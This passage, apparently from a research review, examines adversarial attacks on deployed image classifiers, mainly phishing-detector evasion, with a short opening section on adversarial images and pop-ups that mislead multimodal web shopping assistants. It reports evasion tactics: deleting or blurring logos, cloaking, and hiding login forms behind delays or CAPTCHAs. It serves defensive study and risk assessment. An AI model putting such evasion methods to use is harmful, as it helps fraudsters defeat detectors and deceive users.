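Readable pop-ups pose a similar problem. After Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained a detector on their own attack pages, it stopped all of those pages but also flagged 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups with one type of assistant and 77 per cent with the other.

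Checking the result is more promising than checking the picture. Qian and Kang combined a verification step before each action with image encoders trained to resist perturbations, which reduced the attack's success rate to below 10 per cent with some loss of accuracy. Ordinary software can compare prices without looking at any photograph if the user asked for the cheapest coffee machine, but it has nothing definite to check if the user asked for a nice T-shirt. Asking the user to confirm the purchase may not help either, because the shirt is a genuine product at a plausible price and the user may never see the alternatives.

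### The four cases compared

The table applies the six questions to each scenario. Its last row gives an assessment of how much an attacker would gain from small, optimised perturbations compared with the alternatives.

| Question | Upload filter | Identity check | Perceptual ad blocker | Web assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Someone publishing forbidden content | A fraudster using another person's identity | Publishers and advertising networks | A seller or scammer, at the user's expense |
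| What does the attacker see? | A refusal, or scores if the supplier sells them | Pass or fail | The whole model | Open models in full, but not the user's own assistant |
| How many tries? | Several per account | Few | Unlimited on a local copy | Unlimited on open models, then one picture for many visitors |
| What does a failure cost? | A mark against the account | A rejection and possibly evidence | An unseen advertisement | A missed sale |
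| What must the input still do? | Show viewers the content | Get through live capture | Look like a normal page or advertisement | Look like a normal product and work anywhere on the page |
| Is there an easier route? | Visible edits or unusual file formats | Injected video, forged documents or disguises | Rewriting page code, if the blocker relies on it | Written messages, if the attacker can place them |
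| How useful are small perturbations? | Sometimes useful | Rarely needed | Very useful once the blocker judges only the finished page | Very useful against known open models, uncertain against closed ones |

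## What attackers of deployed systems have been seen to do

Phishing provides the best evidence of how attackers treat deployed image classifiers, because phishing pages are on the open web, where security companies and researchers collect them by the million. Usually only the site that runs an upload filter knows about the filter's mistakes. Many phishing detectors compare a page's logo or screenshot with those of well-known brands, and flag a page that looks like PayPal's but has a different address. The phisher therefore needs a page that still fools people but doesn't match the brand closely enough to be flagged.

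### A hundred pages with inconclusive scores

In July 2022, a security company's deep-learning detector gave inconclusive scores to about 9,000 phishing pages, which the company's experts then had to sort by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues examined these pages to find out what had gone wrong. Most of them looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers selected 100 of the remaining pages to examine more closely.

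*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same detector. The detector marks a page as phishing if it strongly resembles a known brand's site, accepts it if the resemblance is weak, and queues everything in between for an analyst. The 100 pages "evaded" the detector only in that they ended up in this queue. Other parts of the company's system did identify them as phishing, according to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue record reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*.

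The same record counts the tactics. They add up to 147, so many pages combined several.

| Tactic | Count |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Four others, such as background patterns | 27 |

Anyone with an image editor could make these changes, and some may not have been attempts to fool a detector. A blurry or stretched logo can be the result of careless copying. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that an algorithm had computed any of the changes. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no attack that used adversarial examples.

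The way the pages were selected weakens this result. A well-optimised page could score so low that the detector accepts it as harmless and no analyst sees it, so this sample of partly successful pages leaves out the phishers' most successful ones.

### Half a million phishing pages

A much larger study avoids this problem because its pages didn't come from the detectors it tested. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) used pages reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. They kept 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands and ran six published detectors on them. They ran a seventh, DynaPhish, on only 4,190 pages to limit the cost, because it searches Google for every page it checks.

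Ji and colleagues report that the detectors performed 20.7 per cent worse than they did on the curated collections that researchers normally use. The table shows the share of phishing pages that each detector caught and the share of 2,500 snapshots of popular legitimate sites that it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Phishing pages detected | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PhishZoo | 86.3% | 93.9% |
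| Phishpedia | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | 52.7% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 30.3% | 26.4% |
| DynaPhish (smaller sample) | 22.0% | 0% |

PhishZoo flags nearly every page, so its detection rate doesn't show that it can tell phishing pages from legitimate ones. Of the two detectors that raised no false alarms, one missed about half of the phishing pages and the other missed nearly four fifths. Draganovic and colleagues write that companies tune their detectors to avoid false alarms and accept that many phishing pages will get through, so a phisher may not need to use any evasion technique.

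Some of the misses also had little to do with evasion. Phishpedia at first detected 74.5 per cent of the pages that imitated brands on its list. After the researchers added more versions of those brands' logos, it detected 88.0 per cent.

To find out why the detectors failed, the researchers examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of the six detectors. They recorded a cause for each of the 4,000 pages missed by the four detectors that compare logos. Phishers had removed the logo on 5 per cent of these pages, recoloured it on 5 per cent, combined it with another logo on 7 per cent, and added text to the image on 7 per cent. The most common visible difference was an outdated logo, found on 11 per cent, which a phisher could have copied without trying to evade detection.

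On the remaining 40 per cent, the logo looked much like the real one. Another part of the detector caused many of these failures. PhishIntention, for example, checks whether a page asks for login details. In 349 of its 1,000 failures, it found the right logo, but the page failed this check or a similar one. A phisher can exploit this by putting the login form on the next page or replacing it with a QR code.

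### Signs of computed changes

Ji and colleagues suggest that some phishers may adjust their logos to score just below a detector's threshold. PhishIntention and Phishpedia report a match when the similarity reaches 0.83, and most of the normal-looking logos they missed scored between 0.6 and 0.83. But the same pattern would appear if nobody had adjusted anything, because every missed logo scores below the threshold and a fairly good copy will seldom score far below it.

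Their other evidence is a single Facebook logo. They analysed it with LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an image affect a model's output, and found alterations in places that could affect the detector but that people would hardly notice. They treat this only as a possible sign of adversarial manipulation.

Scores on a standard measure of image similarity suggest that most of the normal-looking logos were not genuine logos with nearly invisible perturbations. Identical images score 1, and 93 per cent of these logos scored below 0.7 against the genuine logo. Nearly invisible perturbations would usually leave the score much higher. However, the researchers had to guess which version of the logo each phisher had started from, and a different size or crop also lowers the score.

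The study does set an upper limit on how common invisible perturbations could have been. PhishZoo's results mean little, so the limit is based on the three other logo-based detectors, which account for 3,000 failures. In at most 561 of these (19 per cent), the logo looked normal and no additional check explained the failure, and most of those probably have ordinary causes too. The limit applies only to these published detectors, and a phisher who computed a perturbation would presumably have aimed it at a commercial one.

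Ji and colleagues then made their own alterations to the logos of 110 brands and gave the pages lookalike addresses. The table shows how often two detectors still recognised the pages as phishing. The last row gives the result for the most effective of five kinds of small perturbation, all computed on other models and then used against these detectors.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
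|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Recoloured | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Capital and small letters swapped | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Computed perturbation | 52.7% | 20.0% |

A phisher without access to the detector would do far better to delete the logo than to compute a perturbation for it. Attacks that use feedback from the detector would probably narrow the gap, but they would take more work than deleting the logo.

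### What people notice

Deleting the logo helps a phisher only if visitors still trust the page. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 470 people in the United States. Each person judged 15 screenshots, 7 of which were legitimate. The phishing pages were ordinary for half of the participants and altered for the other half. The altered pages included some of the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had examined and some that Yuan's team had altered to evade its own detector.

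| Kind of page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing page | 51% |
| Real page that evaded the commercial detector | 63% |
| Laboratory page with a background image | 50% |
| Laboratory page with small images at the bottom | 53% |
| Laboratory page with a visible password | 56% |
| Laboratory page with typing errors | 85% |

The real evasive pages deceived people 37 per cent of the time and the ordinary ones 49 per cent, so the phishers seem to have lost about a quarter of their potential victims. Their alterations may not be the reason, because the two sets contained different pages, collected years apart, and the evasive ones imitated only 8 of the 15 brands. The evasive pages may also have been badly made, since 22 per cent of participants' comments explaining their judgements of these pages mentioned the text and only 9 per cent the logo.

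The laboratory pages are a better test of the alterations themselves. Only typing errors made a statistically significant difference to how often people recognised a page as phishing. Only 3 of 89 comments on the pages with a new background mentioned the background. A large, clearly visible alteration can therefore go unnoticed, so attackers have much less reason to keep alterations within a small perturbation bound.

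Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, so people who are just trying to log in would probably be worse at spotting phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants what the study was about, and some pages that had got past the company's detector fooled almost all of them, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised other such pages as phishing.

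### Attacks by criminals and attacks by researchers

Lists of "real-world" attacks on machine learning often mix crimes with demonstrations. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) discusses four cases from MITRE ATLAS, of which only the fraud against the Shanghai tax system was committed by criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) reviews eight cases, and the Shanghai fraud is again the only one in which criminals are known to have deceived a model for gain.

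Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its spam model's scores to the headers of the messages it scanned. In one demonstration, researchers sent it many emails, trained a surrogate model on the scores, and used the surrogate to design messages that evaded Proofpoint's model. They didn't attack the other parts of Proofpoint's system, so the filter as a whole still worked, according to Raff and colleagues. In another demonstration, outsiders found a list of trusted text strings inside the antivirus program Cylance and got malicious files past it by adding those strings to the files.

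| Target | Who attacked | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial phishing detector, 2022 | Phishers | Altered or missing logos and names |
| Shanghai tax system | Fraudsters | Fake video fed into a phone |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Researchers | Surrogate trained on leaked scores |
| Cylance's antivirus program | Researchers | Trusted strings added to malicious files |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | The company's own researchers | Surrogate trained on the detector's answers |
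| Clearview AI's face recognition | Nobody, though researchers found leaked code and passwords | – |

The researchers used surrogates against Proofpoint and Kaspersky, while neither group of criminals is known to have used one. This fits the view that criminals prefer simpler methods, but it could also be because researchers publish their techniques and criminals with a working surrogate have good reason to hide it.

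### The case against the usual assumptions

Eykholt and colleagues argue that attack papers should start earlier, before the attacker has the model or can query it without limit. Their example is a 2023 paper on hiding improper access to hospital records, which assumes that a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the detection software. In its version with partial knowledge, the attacker also knows about 30 per cent of a week's accesses, or nearly 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. Anyone in a position to learn the rest, such as IT staff, could probably bypass the software.

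They also object that such papers leave out everything around the model. Facebook's spam detection, another of the case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues, has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the result depends on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, a spammer can't easily tell which layer stopped a message or whether a deep network examined it.

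In an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, Square Attack always fooled a small, undefended image classifier. When a version of the Blacklight detector monitored the queries, the attack succeeded undetected in only 24 of 100 trials. Also training the classifier on adversarial examples reduced this to 13. An attacker can get around the detector by sending enough harmless queries between the attack queries, but has to guess how many are needed and pay for them. The detector also misses any attack prepared offline.

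Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that research measures the wrong costs. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they didn't know, using as few queries as possible. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* reports that the winner needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution. The third-placed entrant was the first to submit one and needed 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and web pages rather than on an attack algorithm. The third-placed entrant, for example, used JavaScript to recreate the phishing pages. Another participant sent 110,222 queries and scored 3 points out of 70.

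### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues conclude that most applications have no immediate need for robust models, meaning models that are hard to fool with adversarial examples. Their argument rests on a simple comparison of errors. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is wrong no more often on attacks than on other inputs. The two error rates are then

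ordinary: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA

robust: 1 − A + z.

The robust model makes fewer errors only if the accuracy it loses on ordinary inputs is less than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be more than 94.05 per cent accurate. Current methods fall far short of that. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, training on adversarial examples reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.07 to 82.60 per cent. By this rule, that loss would be worthwhile only if more than 11 per cent of all inputs were attacks.

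That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same loss of accuracy becomes worthwhile once about one input in 790 is an attack. Raff and colleagues recognise that the harm can differ this much, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile therefore depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, and operators seldom know either.

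They advise making attacks harder by other means first, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or retraining the model regularly. They don't dismiss the threat to web applications. Of the kinds of attack they consider, evasion without full access to the model is the only one they call realistic, by which they mean that a robust model would be an important defence. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models others build on, and for models that users can take apart on their own devices, which would include Chrome's phishing classifier.

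### Evasion that nobody notices

A successful evasion leaves little evidence, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge. They say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that would recognise an adversarial example after the fact.

Later papers have overstated this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detection systems, partly because there is no concrete evidence that attackers use them. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence, so it adds no new observations.

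The question about gradients is also too narrow, because an attacker could use an optimised attack without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, as Square Attack does.

Operators could learn more by checking a random sample of the inputs their models accept, as Raff and colleagues recommend. For an upload filter, this would work even against invisible perturbations, because a reviewer would still see the forbidden picture. If reviewers checked a random 3,000 accepted uploads and found nothing forbidden, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 accepted uploads were forbidden. The check wouldn't show whether a forbidden picture had passed because of an attack or an ordinary mistake, but it would put an upper limit on the share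 of accepted uploads that were successful attacks.

Reports from victims also reveal some evasions that automated systems miss. For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected messages that had passed every security layer and that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. To study them, the researchers had to build a crawler that could get past cloaking, in which a site shows security software a different page from the one victims see.

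Bolster, a company that gets phishing sites taken down, describes similar methods in its account of ten months' work for a large US insurer. The login form was always one step past the page that victims first opened. Delays and CAPTCHAs left automated crawlers with a blank page, and a more robust network doesn't help a detector recognise a logo on a page it never receives. Bolster sells protection against such sites, so its figures need some caution, but the technique is plausible and takes little effort.

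### How long cheap tricks will last

Raff and colleagues expect attackers to turn to optimised perturbations once simpler methods fail. They write that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its model's accuracy, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in.

Detectors can be made to resist particular tricks. PhishIntention reads the text in a logo as well as comparing its shape. It recognised one altered Facebook logo with a similarity of 0.92, while Phishpedia scored the same logo 0.78 and missed it. Adding more logos to the reference list also helped. But the methods that Apruzzese and colleagues found in 2022 had been known for decades, and adding harmless words to a page worked against Chrome's text-based classifier in both 2016 and 2023. Accounts of cloaking suggest that a phisher who can no longer get an altered logo past a detector may hide the page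 instead of optimising its pixels.

If filters learned to recognise borders, speckle and odd colours, attackers who can't hide their input would be under more pressure to change methods than phishers, because they have fewer simple alternatives. A phisher controls the server and can send a crawler something harmless. Someone uploading a photograph has to give the site the same file that it will publish, and a seller's product picture has to be visible to both shoppers and shopping assistants.

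### What AI tools could change

AI tools could also make sophisticated attacks cheap. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not computing an adversarial example. Building such a tool is ordinary software development, so an AI system that writes code could reduce that expense.

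AI could help attackers just as much with the simple methods. In Yuan and colleagues' study, people noticed typing errors more than any other alteration, and they most often cited text as their reason for judging a page to be phishing. A language model can write a login page without spelling mistakes in any major language, which would make phishing more convincing without any attack on the detector's network.

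In the only direct test in these studies, which was small, Ji and colleagues altered some of the logos with SRNet, an older neural network that edits the lettering in images. Phishpedia then detected 70.5 per cent of the pages, slightly more than the 67.7 per cent it detected with unaltered logos, so deleting the logo remained far more effective at evading detection.

The field evidence is too old to show whether phishers have changed their methods. The 100 pages date from July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and Ji and colleagues' collection ends in July 2023. Repeating both studies on recent pages would show whether they have, especially if the researchers also sampled pages that a commercial detector had accepted with a low score.
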